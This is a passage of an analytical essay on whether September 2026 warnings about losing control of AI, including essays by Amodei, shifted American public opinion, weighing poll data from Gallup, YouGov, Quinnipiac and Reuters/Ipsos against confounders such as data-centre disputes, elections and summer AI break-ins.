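Politicians reacted faster than voters. Besides the Sanders bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI. Fortune reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates rushed out proposals to show that they took the issue seriously. In September, Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI safety and jobs.

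There is little sign that AI became a higher priority for voters. Very few people named it in response to Gallup's open question in July or YouGov's a month after Coxon's posts. The two pollsters sort answers differently, so comparing their results could miss a rise from almost nothing to 1% or 2%, but not a jump to the level of health care or immigration.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ordinary people acted, for example by calling their representatives or joining a campaign. It is also hard to say what they should have done. Amodei's three steps include nothing for citizens to do, since companies must take the first and governments most of the rest. People could at least call their representatives about the Sanders bill, though few expected it to pass.

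No November repeat of the September questions seems to be available either, so it is unknown whether any rise in worry lasted. The warnings also continued. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation and argued that the size of the danger depends on choices that companies and governments make. Higher worry in November than in August could therefore mean either that the September warnings had a lasting effect or that people forgot them and then heard new ones.

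### Too much happened at once

Even a large, lasting rise would not show that the warnings caused it. People had also learned of the AI break-ins over the summer. Congressional candidates were campaigning, residents in many towns were fighting data centres, and Xi Jinping was about to visit the United States with AI likely on the agenda. A respondent in rural Virginia who told Quinnipiac in September that AI does more harm than good might have been thinking of Coxon, or of a data centre being built on the next farm.

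The polls' starting dates help a little in interpreting their results. Reuters and Ipsos took their earlier reading in August, when the first break-ins had already had some time to affect opinion. Quinnipiac took its earlier reading in March, so its comparison covers the break-ins, the warnings and everything else that happened over six months. That makes it a worse measure of the warnings' effect but a more surprising result, because all of those things together did not raise the share of people who expected more harm than good. Something may have pushed opinion the other way, such as people finding more uses for their chatbots.

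Comparing changes in different worries would be more useful than another national total for judging whether the September warnings changed opinion. The warnings were about losing control of AI, not about electricity. If they had an effect, concern about AI acting on its own should have risen more than concern about power bills, and it should have risen more among people who had heard of Coxon or Amodei than among otherwise similar people who hadn't. If both worries rose together, the data centres or the campaign would be a better explanation.

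People in other countries heard the same warnings without an American election, so their reactions provide a rough check on the campaign's effect. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain in the week of the warnings. This suggests the American campaign was not the only cause of rising concern, but Britons had also read about the break-ins, which may have worried them too.

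Better data could separate the effects of the warnings from those of the election and the data centres, but probably never completely from those of the break-ins. Amodei gave OpenAI's incident as one of his two reasons for writing. Many people will have learned of it, or first understood why it mattered, from coverage of his essay, so the warning and the event reached them as the same piece of news.
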